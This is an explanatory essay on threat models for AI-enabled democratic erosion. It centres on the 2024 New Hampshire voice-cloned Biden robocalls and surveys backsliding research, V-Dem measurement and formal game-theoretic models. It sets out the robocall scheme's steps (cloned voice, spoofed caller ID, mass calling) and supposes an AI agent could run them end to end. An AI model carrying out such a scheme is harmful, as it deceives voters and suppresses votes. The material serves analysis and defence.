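# Threat models for AI-enabled erosion of democratic institutions

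## What democratic erosion and a threat model are

Democratic erosion is any decline in how well democratic institutions such as elections, courts and legislatures work, whether or not anyone intends it. Political scientists were studying it long before artificial intelligence (AI) became part of the subject. Much of the concern about AI is that software can now produce speech, text and some kinds of office work for very little money, while many democratic procedures date from a time when all of that took human effort. Whether this change matters in a given case depends on the details. A threat model sets them out in a structured way: what needs protection, who or what endangers it, by which steps, and what could stop each step.

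A small attack on an American election in January 2024 is a good first case because regulators, prosecutors and a civil court all examined it and left a long public record.

### The New Hampshire robocalls

On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, thousands of likely Democratic voters in New Hampshire received an automated phone call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It was two days before the state's presidential primary, the vote in which a party's supporters choose their candidate. The voice used one of Biden's favorite words, "malarkey", and asked people to "save your vote for the November election". Biden had not recorded the message, and voting in the primary does not affect anyone's right to vote in November.

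The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, reconstructed the scheme from emails, text messages and company records. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Steve Kramer, a veteran political consultant, wrote the script himself. On the Saturday morning he emailed it to an acquaintance, a street magician familiar with AI tools. The magician, who earned $150, ran it through voice software from Eleven Labs and sent back two versions a little over an hour later.

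The rest of the job needed no AI. Kramer already had a list of likely Democratic voters. He searched public campaign-finance filings for the phone number of the treasurer of a group that was urging voters to write Biden's name on the ballot. He then told Voice Broadcasting, a company that sells automated calling, to show that number as the caller ID, a practice regulators call spoofing. He wanted a local number because people are more likely to pick up. By 7:12 p.m. on Sunday the company had placed 9,581 calls. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, working draft, March 2026) cites an estimate of 25,000 voters, but the lower figure is better because it comes from the calling firms' own records. Kramer had first asked the company about placing roughly 25,000 calls, which may be the source of the larger figure.

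Recipients began to expose the deception within minutes by calling the number on their screens. The treasurer left dinner and spent the rest of that night and all of Monday correcting the message. That Monday, news outlets also covered the calls, the White House confirmed that the recording was fake, and the state attorney general opened an investigation. Finding the author took longer. An industry group that traces illegal calls followed them to Lingo Telecom, the first phone company in the chain. Lingo named a firm called Life Corporation, whose records led to Voice Broadcasting and its client. Kramer said nothing in public until the magician went to the press on 23 February, and he took responsibility three days later.

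Kramer has always maintained that he meant the calls as a warning about AI. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, by Ramer of the Associated Press, reports that he recalled thinking, "This is going to be my one good deed this year." NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports that he had worked for Dean Phillips, Biden's challenger for the nomination, whose campaign denied any part in the scheme. His claim that the calls were a warning is hard to reconcile with his conduct at the time. The magician said Kramer asked him to delete their emails and told him that nobody could trace the call. The FCC concluded that Kramer intended to deceive voters into not voting.

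### What the calls put at risk

Whether this was a threat to democracy depends on what the word covers. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg that scores countries largely from expert judgments, builds its answer on the political scientist Robert Dahl, who in 1971 set out the institutions that make up what he called polyarchy. As Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, apply his conditions, electoral democracy exists when:

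- elections are free, fair and recurring;
- elected officials hold political power in fact as well as on paper;
- suffrage is universal;
- parties and candidates can form and compete freely;
- freedoms of speech, media and civil society keep the contest reasonably level.

Liberal democracy adds limits on whoever wins elections. The legislature and the judiciary can check the executive, and a strong rule of law secures equal civil liberties. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index combines these limits with the electoral conditions in one score from 0 to 1. The two can change separately. In V-Dem's figures for the United States in 2025, the score for legislative constraints on the president fell by a third while the electoral components held steady.

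Kramer's calls related to the electoral conditions, and only in one contest. A voter who wrongly believes she must choose between voting in January and voting in November still has the right to vote, but she can no longer use it properly.

Political scientists also sort these institutions by who holds the government to account. Vertical accountability is the power of citizens to reward, punish or replace those who govern, above all by voting. The New Hampshire primary, for example, gave Democrats a chance to reject a sitting president. Biden's name was not on the ballot, but he won through write-in votes. Horizontal accountability is the power of courts, legislatures, auditors and similar bodies to check the executive. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), for example, the Supreme Court barred the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, from imposing fines for securities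 fraud through in-house proceedings, without a jury. The robocalls targeted vertical accountability and did not affect the courts' power over the government.

### Erosion and backsliding

Democratic backsliding is a narrower term than erosion and means the deliberate removal of constraints on an elected executive, usually by that executive. Its best-known form is executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader weakens the checks on executive power step by step, often by legal means such as a statute that changes how judges are selected. Backsliding is always someone's deliberate act, so it makes sense to ask what the leader wants and who can refuse to cooperate.

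Erosion includes backsliding, attacks by private individuals, and losses that nobody planned. Kramer's robocalls were deliberate, but they do not count as backsliding because he held no office and his calls did not free an executive from any check on its power. The distinction matters because a court or a party can defy a leader who is dismantling constraints, but when a procedure stops working because circumstances have changed, there is no one to defy and the procedure itself has to change.

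### The parts of a threat model

Threat modelling comes from computer security, where engineers list the ways into a system before an attacker finds them. A threat model for democratic institutions has seven parts.

| Part | Question | New Hampshire, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | What needs protection? | The presidential primary, and voters' correct understanding of when they may vote |
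| Actor or process | Who or what endangers it? | One consultant and the people and firms he paid |
| AI capability | What does AI contribute? | A convincing copy of a known voice, for $150 |
| Weakness | What does the threat exploit? | Phone networks that passed on a false caller ID; trust in a president's voice and a local number |
| Steps | What has to happen, in order? | Script, recording, false number, voter list, mass calling; then the voter answers, believes the message and stays home |
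| Harm | What does the public lose? | Votes; also the time and good name of the treasurer |
| Safeguard | What could stop a step? | Customer checks by the voice and calling firms, authentication of caller ID, quick correction, legal penalties |

The individual steps are the most useful part of the threat model, because each can fail separately and the evidence for each differs. The evidence is excellent for the steps up to the mass calling, but there is almost none for the last two. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) in the civil case records that all three voters who sued had recognized the call as a fake and had gone on to vote. Three plaintiffs are too few to generalize from, and people who sue over an election are probably harder to fool than most. But no one had to prove that anyone stayed home, because New Hampshire's voter-suppression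 statute forbids "knowingly attempting to prevent or deter" a person from voting, and the caller-ID law requires an intent to defraud or harm, whatever the result. The case therefore shows that the attack was cheap and easy to mount, but not how well such attacks work.

The row for AI also deserves some suspicion. A competent impressionist could have made the same recording, and the FCC fined Kramer for the false caller ID, which has nothing to do with AI. The software made one step cheaper, faster and less dependent on skill. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues make the stronger argument that checking content has not become easier to the same degree. Kramer's part took a weekend, while the response took a day and a half of the treasurer's time before the vote and then months of work by the FCC, the state's attorney general and a national task force of attorneys general. The verification gap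 is this difference between the small effort needed to produce plausible content and the greater effort needed to check it.

### What the penalties amounted to

Legal penalties come last in the chain, after the votes are in, so they can only deter the next person. The penalties in this case were severe on paper. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was so egregious. Lingo Telecom settled for $1 million and promised stricter checks on its customers and on caller IDs.

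The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) reports that the state indicted Kramer on 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate. He went to trial on 11 of each, and in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 22. Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI, but his lawyers' legal arguments did not concern AI. They relied on the room left by a law written for ordinary elections and ordinary impostors. The Democratic National Committee had refused to sanction the primary after a dispute over its date, so his lawyers called it a straw poll that the suppression law did not cover. They added that the recording never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate.

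The civil suit by the League of Women Voters and the three voters ended in November 2025, when the court ordered Kramer to pay each voter $7,500 and banned similar calls nationwide. Kramer never appeared, so the court took the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true without a trial. He told reporters that he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

For now, Kramer is within his rights not to pay the larger sum. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that, under a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling, an FCC fine is not binding until the Justice Department sues and wins before a jury. The department has five years from the date of the order to sue, which in Kramer's case means until September 2029. The government can win such suits. In the same month, a federal appeals court upheld a $9.9 million fine against another robocaller,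 Scott Rhodes, and rejected his claim that the calls were protected political speech (National Law Review, 2026). His fine was about the same per call as Kramer's. Still, a consultant considering a similar stunt would notice that the phone company, not Kramer, agreed to pay $1 million.

### Threats with no attacker

The robocalls were a deliberate threat because somebody chose the target and wanted the harm. A structural threat has no attacker and arises from many separate uses of AI. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues illustrate it with public comment, the procedure by which agencies invite citizens to respond to proposed rules. Suppose an agency verifies identities so well that every comment comes from a real person. If most of those people now have AI write for them, officials can no longer judge how much the writers know or care from the polish, careful argument or volume of the comments.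 The agency can still misread what the public wants, even though no one has cheated.

The example is hypothetical, and one can object that form letters and hired lobbyists blurred these signals long before AI. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues largely concede this. They claim that AI intensifies old inequalities of access by changing the resources participation requires, and they accept that easier writing and coordination could also make new and better institutions possible. Which effect is stronger has to be determined empirically for each institution.

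A threat model can handle such a case if it describes a process instead of an actor and omits penalties from the list of safeguards, since every participant is behaving lawfully and often sensibly. Researchers can still check each step by asking whether people write with AI, whether officials rely on fluency as a sign of effort, and whether decisions change as a result.

### Language models and AI agents

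The New Hampshire recording came from a text-to-speech program, which reads a script aloud in a chosen voice. Most of the systems discussed in debates about AI and democracy are language models, the basis of current chatbots. Developers train a language model on very large amounts of text until it predicts well what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a database, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Agents can therefore produce actions as well as text, and by March 2026 Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted administrative action among the things that general-purpose AI makes cheaper to produce.

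Agents complicate a threat model because one system can do several steps that used to need separate people. Kramer needed a magician to make the voice and a company to place the calls. An agent could in principle write the script, find the treasurer's number in the public filings and order the calls. The companies would still have the kind of records that led investigators to Kramer, but the scheme would not need someone like the magician, who called a reporter.

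## How political scientists describe and measure democratic decline

Research on democratic decline is mostly about people who held office, usually after winning an election. By comparing these cases, political scientists have identified the steps such leaders took and the people whose cooperation they needed, which is much of the information needed for a threat model. AI plays little part in this research, so it shows how democracies weakened without AI and which steps AI might now make easier.

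### Older and newer ways to undo a democracy

Bermeo (2016) provides a widely used classification in *On Democratic Backsliding*. She uses "backsliding" for any weakening or removal of democratic institutions by people inside the state, which covers coups against elected leaders as well as elected leaders who weaken institutions themselves. She found that three blatant forms had become rarer since the Cold War, while three subtler ones had persisted or spread.

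| Older form | Newer form | Example of the newer form |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended coup: soldiers or other state elites seize power and set no end to their rule | Promissory coup: the plotters claim to defend democracy and promise elections | Honduras, 2009 |
| Executive coup: an elected leader suspends the constitution in one stroke | Executive aggrandizement: an elected leader weakens checks one by one, through votes and decrees | Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan |
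| Election-day fraud: stuffed ballot boxes and false counts | Strategic manipulation: the government tilts the contest long before polling day, mostly by legal means | Ecuador under Rafael Correa |

In Honduras, coup plotters removed President Manuel Zelaya, and the country held elections five months later. Zelaya organized a boycott, his ally in the presidential race withdrew, and the National Party, a key member of the coup coalition, won the presidency and the legislature. Coups of this kind made up 35% of successful coups before 1990 and 85% afterwards. Bermeo followed twelve of them in democracies, and by the time she wrote, only Lesotho's had led to a clear improvement in political and civil rights.

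Turkey is an example of the slower method, and each change there had the backing of an elected majority or a referendum. Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election by a wide margin and passed more than five hundred laws in its first two years. In 2010 voters approved two dozen constitutional changes in a referendum, and the president gained the power to name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges. Within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts.

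Correa rewrote Ecuador's rules for licensing parties, drawing electoral districts and allocating seats. In the 2013 legislative election, his party won 73% of the seats and its nearest rival won less than 9%. The seat count alone doesn't show how much of the victory came from the new rules. Bermeo notes that Correa's redistributive programs had also brought unprecedented drops in poverty and income inequality. She discusses Ecuador under aggrandizement, which often accompanies manipulation of elections.

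This makes safeguards hard to design. Courts and election observers that wait for someone to break the law may wait for years, because the leader is changing the law. Proving bad intent is also difficult, since healthy democracies often revise their election and media laws.

The classification is now less accurate on coups, which have returned since Bermeo's data on them ended in 2014. Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, carried out an executive coup in 2021, and soldiers or insurgents have taken power in Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger, Myanmar and Afghanistan. A threat model for a country whose army may attempt a coup should still consider that risk first.

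### Why the gradual methods work

*The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2021) proposes three mechanisms to explain backsliding in sixteen cases from Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa and the United States.

The first mechanism is polarization. When each side thinks the other would ruin the country, supporters are slow to punish their own leader for breaking rules, because doing so would let the other side into power. The second is control of the legislature. A leader with a loyal majority can pass the laws he wants, confirm friendly judges and prevent inquiries into his own conduct. The third is that the changes come in small steps. Few people march against a change in how a judicial council fills its seats, and opposition parties disagree about whether there is an emergency yet. *Backsliding* (2021), Haggard and Kaufman's longer study, treats this slow pace as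 a cause in its own right, since each step strengthens the leader while his opponents are still arguing. Formal models of backsliding make this argument precise.

Bermeo adds that small steps divide people because the first to object are usually those directly affected, such as judges and journalists, and a government can easily dismiss them as special interests defending their privileges.

These mechanisms suggest asking whether a new technology makes voters more hostile to the other party, lets a leader do without a loyal legislature, or makes each step smaller or harder to notice. An AI system that does none of these may still do harm, but it does not obviously help a leader follow the Turkish route.

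Later work splits that route into several. Riedl, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*, compare fifteen countries, chosen so that some had recovered, some had weakened and some had become authoritarian. They describe four pathways:

- **Legislative capture.** A disciplined ruling party passes the laws that free the executive from its checks. This is the most common pathway, and their cases are India, Turkey, Serbia, Moldova, Hungary and Poland.
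- **Plebiscitary override.** A popular leader who lacks a majority goes around the legislature with a referendum or a new constitutional assembly, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela.
- **Executive power grab.** The leader acts alone and shuts down or bypasses the other branches.
- **Elite collusion.** Political and business elites share power and its profits among themselves, and citizens lose influence even though no single leader dominates.

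Each pathway closes off some ways for opponents to resist and leaves others open, which is useful for the safeguards part of a threat model. A leader who rules through a captured legislature still needs elections to justify his actions, so elections remain worth contesting. Turkey's opposition won the 2024 local elections after two decades of Erdoğan's rule. Opposition parties in Serbia and Venezuela gave up that chance when they boycotted elections.

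Real cases do not always follow a single path. Nord and colleagues report that in 2025 the US president signed 225 executive orders, while Congress passed only 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. This happened even though the president's party controlled both houses, which looks like the setting for legislative capture. In Peru, Congress itself has led the attack on other institutions, so a threat model that covers only the president would miss that case.

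### Whether voters ask for it

Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt tried to move the alarm earlier, to the point before a dangerous politician wins office. Their 2018 book *How Democracies Die* gives four warning signs. A politician should worry people if he or she:

- rejects the rules of democracy, for example by refusing to accept an election result;
- denies that political opponents are legitimate;
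- tolerates or encourages violence;
- shows a willingness to restrict the civil liberties of opponents or the press.

Levitsky and Ziblatt want party leaders to keep candidates who show these signs off the ballot, but many authoritarian candidates don't show them early enough for that to work.

In *Misunderstanding Democratic Backsliding*, Carothers and Hartnett (2024) tested the common idea that voters abandon democracy when it fails to improve their lives. They examined the elections that brought backsliding leaders to power in twelve countries, including Brazil, Hungary, India, Turkey and the United States. For each country, they asked whether democracy's poor results had led to the leader's election, whether the leader had campaigned against democracy, and whether citizens embraced the erosion once it began.

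Neither the economic record nor the winners' campaigns give the idea much support. In the five years before the decisive election, inequality was falling in eight of the twelve countries and roughly stable in the other four. Poverty fell in nine. Only Brazil, Hungary and Tunisia had been through a major downturn. Only three winners promised specifically antidemocratic actions: Rodrigo Duterte and Donald Trump in 2016 and Jair Bolsonaro in 2018. Erdoğan ran in 2002 as a democratic alternative to the old parties, and Western governments praised his early reforms. Carothers and Hartnett conclude that democracies "erode from the top", a phrase they take from Larry Bartels's research on Europe.

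The warning signs are more useful when applied to a politician's past than to their campaign. Daniel Ortega had already run an authoritarian government in Nicaragua before he campaigned in 2006 on love and reconciliation. Nayib Bukele had ordered cyberattacks on newspapers that criticized him when he was mayor of San Salvador. Looking for the same signs would have turned up much less in Narendra Modi's 2014 economic platform, or in Saied, a constitutional scholar whose opponent looked like the greater risk.

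The claim that backsliding comes "from the top" needs two qualifications. All twelve countries backslid, so the comparison can show that economic failure is not necessary for backsliding, but it can't show whether failure makes backsliding more likely. Testing that would require a matching set of democracies that performed badly and survived. Voters also matter more once the leader is in office. Bukele's approval has at times passed 90%, and he won reelection in 2024 with almost 85% of the vote. Many of these voters never asked for weaker courts but willingly accepted them in exchange for policies they liked.

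So a threat model doesn't have to include persuading millions of people to reject democracy. The leader needs to win one ordinary election and then get past the officials and institutions that could stop him. Carothers and Hartnett therefore advise governments that fund democracy programs to spend the money on strengthening those institutions.

### From expert answers to an index

Case studies explain how particular countries declined. Researchers need a measure to say how many countries are declining, or how fast, and the most detailed one is V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index.

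V-Dem builds the index from a questionnaire for experts on each country. They choose from graded answers, mostly on scales from 0 to 4, to questions such as how likely the legislature would be to investigate an executive that broke the law. More than 4,200 experts take part, and usually five or more answer each question about a country. About 61% come from or live in the country they mainly score.

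Some experts are stricter than others, so one may give a 2 where another would give a 3 for the same conditions. V-Dem's statistical model estimates how strict and how reliable each expert is, based partly on scores from experts who rate more than one country and partly on experts' ratings of short descriptions of invented countries. The model then produces a best estimate for each question, with a margin of uncertainty.

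V-Dem then combines related questions into components such as legislative constraints or freedom of expression, and combines the components into two larger scores: the Electoral Democracy Index for the electoral conditions, and a liberal component for the limits on whoever wins. V-Dem's codebook gives the final step as:

Liberal Democracy Index = 0.25 × E + 0.25 × C + 0.5 × E × C

C is the liberal component and E is the Electoral Democracy Index raised to the power 1.585, which lowers middling scores (0.5 becomes about 0.33). Because half the weight is on the product of the two, strength in one cannot fully make up for weakness in the other. A country with perfect elections and no checks on the winner would score 0.25.

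### The 2026 results

Nord and colleagues count 44 countries as autocratizing in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005. The term covers any substantial decline in democracy, including in countries that were already autocracies. They count a country if its Electoral Democracy Index has fallen by at least 0.1 since its decline began. That may have been many years earlier, so the figure does not show how many countries became much less democratic in 2025. Ten of the 44 were added to the count that year.

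The largest change was in the United States. Its score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in a year, a drop of 24%, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. According to Nord and colleagues, a comparable decline took more than four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary, and about a decade each under Narendra Modi in India and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey.

Legislative constraints fell furthest, from 0.86 to 0.61. That is a drop of 29%, slightly less than the one-third given in the report. The American score for whether the legislature investigates the executive in practice fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025, on a scale of 0 to 4. Judicial constraints fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84. This pattern fits Haggard and Kaufman's emphasis on the legislature.

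The steady scores for suffrage, elected officials and clean elections are weaker evidence of stability than they seem. V-Dem's experts score the quality of elections only in election years, so the 2025 figures describe the 2024 vote and don't reflect what happened to election administration during 2025. Freedom of expression, which also counts toward the electoral index, fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73.

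In a commentary printed with Nord and colleagues' report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators argue that the report overstates global democratic decline. They stand by the data but question how the report summarizes it. They point out that between 2024 and 2025, 175 of 179 countries showed no statistically significant change on the Liberal Democracy Index, and the world average fell from 0.374 to 0.372.

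Much of the difference comes from weighting. Democracy in 2025 was back at its 1995 level if every country counts equally, but at its 1978 level if countries are weighted by population, because India and the United States then pull the average down. The population-weighted figure describes the level of democracy the average person lives under. The equal-weighted figure is more useful for assessing the risk to a particular country, because it better reflects how common serious decline is.

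### The argument over expert scores

A more basic objection is that experts may have changed how they judge countries. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) replaced expert judgments with indicators that outsiders can check, such as whether ruling parties lose elections and accept defeat. It found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade.

Two explanations could account for the mismatch between expert ratings and checkable indicators. Constant news about democratic decline may have made experts more pessimistic, so that they give lower ratings for the same conduct. Or leaders may have switched to subtler methods that the indicators miss. The second explanation is close to Bermeo's account. A government that gives itself an unfair advantage years before an election can still count the votes honestly, so a researcher who tracks only vote counts and winners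 would not detect the change until the opposition had stopped winning.

V-Dem's researchers responded to the criticism. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues tested whether the project's experts had become systematically more pessimistic in recent years and found no evidence that they had. They also argue that the line between objective and subjective measures is much less sharp than it looks, because counting elections or turnovers of power first requires judgment about what qualifies as one.

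In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used observable facts to predict the scores that expert-based indexes would give. They found no change or, at most, a modest decline in the average level of democracy. Two of them, John Gerring and Daniel Pemstein, had also signed V-Dem's reply, so the two sides of the debate overlap. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, their response to critics, Little and Meng accept that both explanations may be partly true.

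The two sides disagree less about the world average than their headlines suggest. V-Dem's equal-weighted average is about 10% below its 2012 peak, a fairly modest decline. General pessimism among experts also cannot easily explain the American result, because it should have lowered scores in many countries at once, and almost none changed significantly that year. Experts on the United States may still share a dislike of its president that biases their answers. V-Dem adjusts for some experts being stricter than others, but this would not fully remove a bias that nearly all of them shared.

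*Unwelcome Change* (Waldner and Lust 2018) reports that different datasets agree well on how democratic each country is, with correlations of about 0.85, but poorly on which countries are changing, where the average correlation is only 0.33. One dataset records movement toward autocracy in fewer than 3% of its cases and another in more than 11%. Waldner and Lust would count a case as backsliding only if at least two of competition, participation and accountability get worse. This is a reasonable way to avoid treating every dispute over district boundaries as a threat to democracy. Applied to AI, it would also exclude many incidents like the New Hampshire calls, which were criminal or close to it but left democratic institutions intact.

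Indexes are also limited for threat modelling because they can show that legislative oversight collapsed in a given year, but not which actions caused it. To identify those actions, the Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) recommends event data, which are dated records of particular acts of erosion and resistance, though these are hard to combine into comparisons between countries. The dismissal of inspectors general at 17 or more US agencies in 2025 is one such event. It has a date, a person who gave the order and a check that stopped working as a result, so it can be used directly as a step in a threat model.

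The US midterm elections in November 2026 will provide new evidence for both methods. V-Dem's experts will score the quality of an American election for the first time since 2024, and anyone can observe whether the president's party accepts the result if it loses.

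## A formal model of backsliding and where AI enters it

Political scientists use formal models to study why a president who dismisses an inspector general expects to get away with it, and why the people who could resist do or don't try. A record of the dismissal shows which check stopped working, but it doesn't explain these decisions. Formal models treat politics as a game in the mathematical sense, in which each participant has goals and a few possible moves, and picks the best move given what the others are likely to do.

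*Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten of these models and builds a single framework that covers them all. The framework does not include AI, but it is useful for identifying AI's effects because it breaks an attempt at backsliding into a few quantities that a new technology might raise or lower.

### The model step by step

The participants are the incumbent, the electorate, and a restrainer, who might be a court, the opposition party or a faction of the incumbent's own party. Each has a preferred policy and is worse off the further actual policy lies from it. The incumbent also values holding office for its own sake. Grillo and colleagues call the incumbent "he" and the restrainer "she".

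1. The incumbent chooses the size of his attempt to weaken democracy, ρ (rho). Zero means no attempt. A larger number might stand for a law that extends his term or restricts the press.
2. The restrainer decides whether to oppose him. The letter b is 1 if she does and 0 if she doesn't. Opposing costs her an amount c, whether or not she wins.
3. If she opposes, she defeats the attempt with probability q, which measures her strength. The attempt therefore passes with probability 1 − bq. That is 1 − q if she fights and certainty if she doesn't.
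4. The incumbent proposes a policy. Existing institutions let him move policy up to a distance z from where it stands now. If his attempt passed, the limit widens to z + r, where r is the size of the successful attempt. If it failed, r is zero.
5. Voters decide whether to support him. With their support he stays in office. Without it he still stays with probability φ(r) (phi), which rises with r. If he loses office, policy stays as it was.

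The last quantity, φ, measures how far elections have stopped working. When φ is zero, voters can always remove the incumbent. When it is 0.4, an incumbent whom voters have rejected keeps power four times in ten. An attempt can widen the incumbent's policy range, raise φ, or do both.

### When the restrainer gives up

As an invented example, suppose the restrainer in step 2 loses L = 10 if the attempt succeeds. If she gives in, she loses 10 for certain. If she fights, she loses c whatever the outcome and another 10 if she is defeated, so her expected loss is c + (1 − q) × 10. Fighting is the better choice when qL is greater than c.

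| Situation | q | c | Expected loss if she fights | Her choice | Chance the attempt passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 3 | 8 | Fights | 50% |
| Opposing becomes costlier | 0.5 | 6 | 11 | Gives in | 100% |
| She becomes weaker | 0.25 | 3 | 10.5 | Gives in | 100% |
| Auditing tools make her stronger | 0.8 | 3 | 5 | Fights | 20% |

The cost of opposition, c, has no effect on the outcome until it crosses a threshold, which is 5 when q is 0.5. Raising c from 3 to 4.9 leaves the attempt's chance of success at 50%, but raising it to 5.1 increases that chance to 100%. A government could therefore intimidate judges or journalists for years without visibly weakening resistance, and an observer would be wrong to conclude that the intimidation was harmless, because it could have brought c closer to the threshold.

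Weakening the restrainer, by contrast, raises the attempt's chance of success gradually, from 50% to 70% as q falls from 0.5 toward 0.3. The chance then jumps to 100% when she stops fighting.

The example also makes Haggard and Kaufman's point about small steps precise. Suppose the incumbent splits his attempt in two, so that the restrainer stands to lose 5 from each half. At the starting values, qL for each half is 2.5, which is less than the 3 she would lose by fighting. She lets both halves pass and loses the full 10 for certain, although she would have fought a single attempt of the same size.

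This only works if she judges each step by itself. If she knew that the first step would lead to the second, and that winning now would end the matter, she would count the whole 10 and fight. An incumbent who wants to move in small steps therefore gains from keeping people unsure where he is heading.

### Who restrains the incumbent, and from what

Grillo and colleagues sort the ten models by who restrains the incumbent and how he undermines democracy. The restraint comes either from voters or from other elites, such as legislators, judges and party leaders. The incumbent either manipulates elections, which raises φ, or aggrandizes himself, which widens his policy range. The table gives the main difficulty in each case.

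| | Voters restrain him | Other elites restrain him |
|---|---|---|
| **Electoral manipulation** | Voters who dislike the challenger overlook the manipulation | Opposition leaders may raise false alarms; his own party may protect a popular leader |
| **Executive aggrandizement** | Voters can't tell a sincere reformer from a would-be autocrat | Legislators may want the same powers used in a future emergency |

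Several of these models have results that are useful for thinking about AI. Helmke, Kroeger and Paine describe two parties that could each tilt elections when in office, for instance by redrawing districts. Neither does so, because the other would retaliate as soon as it won. This restraint lasts only if neither party can tilt elections very far and both can tilt them about equally.

In Miller's model, a public that is quicker to defend democracy can make it less stable by encouraging false alarms. An opposition leader receives an imperfect signal that the incumbent is planning a power grab and can call citizens into the streets. If the protest removes him, she takes his place, so she is tempted to raise the alarm without good evidence. When citizens mobilize very readily, she does this too often, and the incumbent responds by attempting more power grabs.

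In the model by Howell, Shepsle and Wolton, the restrainer lets the incumbent have some extra authority now because she thinks she may agree with him in a later crisis, such as a war or an epidemic. By the time she wants to resist, that authority is the new baseline, and opposing him only stops him from getting more.

The same social change can have opposite effects in different cells of the table. Polarization among voters makes electoral manipulation more likely, but the models disagree about how polarization affects aggrandizement. A restrainer who wants very different policies from the incumbent is more likely to oppose aggrandizement, which lowers the risk. A claim that AI endangers democracy by polarizing people therefore needs to specify who is polarized and what the incumbent is trying to do.

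### Svolik on polarized voters

Throughout the 2000s, between 70 and 90% of Venezuelans expressed support for democracy, for example by agreeing that it is the best system of government despite its problems. Many of them also supported Hugo Chávez while he dismantled it. Svolik (2019), in *Polarization versus Democracy*, explains this as a trade-off. To punish her own side's leader for breaking the rules, a voter has to help elect someone whose policies she detests, and the further apart the two sides are, the more she gives up by doing so.

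His model puts voters on a line from left to right. In a fair contest, each informed voter chooses the nearer candidate, so the dividing point lies halfway between the two candidates. Manipulation by the incumbent annoys all informed voters equally and moves the dividing point toward him. The incumbent loses the voters between the old point and the new one, but a polarized electorate has few voters there because most are at the two ends. Manipulation also wins him votes among uninformed voters, who don't weigh policy.

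The appendix to Svolik's *When Polarization Trumps Civic Virtue* (2020) works out how much manipulation is best for an incumbent who wants to win, on a scale from 0 to 1:

best level of manipulation = [α ÷ (1 − α)] × [M × x ÷ (δ × (1 − π))]

Here α is the share of uninformed voters, M is how effectively manipulation wins them over, and x is the distance of each candidate's platform from the center. The parameter δ is how much informed voters dislike manipulation, and π is the share of informed voters at the two extremes. If the formula gives more than 1, the incumbent manipulates as much as he can.

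Svolik graphs the model with α and M at one half, x at one quarter and δ at 1. With those values, an incumbent facing no polarization chooses a manipulation level of 0.125 and wins 56% of the time. If half the informed voters are at the extremes, the level doubles to 0.25 and he wins about 63% of the time. If seven-eighths are, he manipulates to the maximum and always wins. The terms multiply, so a better tool for swaying uninformed voters adds more manipulation where polarization is already high. Doubling M raises the level from 0.125 to 0.25 when there is no polarization, and from 0.25 to 0.5 when half the informed voters are at the extremes.

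Svolik tested the trade-off in Venezuela in late 2016 by asking people to choose between two invented candidates. The left-wing candidate would spend more on the government's social programs, and the right-wing candidate would close them. When both promised an impartial supreme court and electoral commission, 37% chose the right-wing candidate. When the left-wing candidate would keep the existing, heavily biased bodies, 54% did. Among people who placed themselves furthest left, support for the right-wing candidate rose only from 2% to 5%.

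Svolik reports that undemocratic positions reduced candidates' vote share by up to 35% across Turkey, Venezuela and the United States, and that moderates punished these candidates most. The Venezuelan figures fit the claim about moderates less well. Support hardly changed among people at point 5 of the ten-point left-right scale, while it changed by 21 percentage points among those furthest right. The groups were small, with fewer than fifty people in each comparison at point 5, so this is only a mild objection.

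By March 2026 Svolik had run such experiments in about 20 countries. In Democracy Paradox's interview *Milan Svolik Asks* (2026), he said it was very hard to find any group that rewards undemocratic behavior, and that most people who vote for an undemocratic candidate know they are accepting such behavior. Earlier in the same survey, they had rated the same practice as undemocratic when it was described as happening in another country.

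Real elections are a better test than choices between invented candidates, which have no consequences. Istanbul voted twice for mayor in 2019, with the same candidates, after the ruling party had the first result overturned. According to Grillo and colleagues, Svolik's study of the rerun suggests that the party lost ground mainly because opponents turned out and some of its own voters stayed home, and less because voters switched sides. Svolik's model fits this finding poorly because everyone in the model votes, so a supporter can punish the incumbent only by voting for the challenger.

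### Advantages that accumulate

*Democracy and its Vulnerabilities* (Luo and Przeworski, 2023) drops Svolik's assumption that voters care about democracy for its own sake. Its voters want good policy and value elections only as a way to get a better leader later. The incumbent starts with no unfair advantage. In each period he can tilt the contest a little further, and the advantage carries over, so φ rises from one election to the next.

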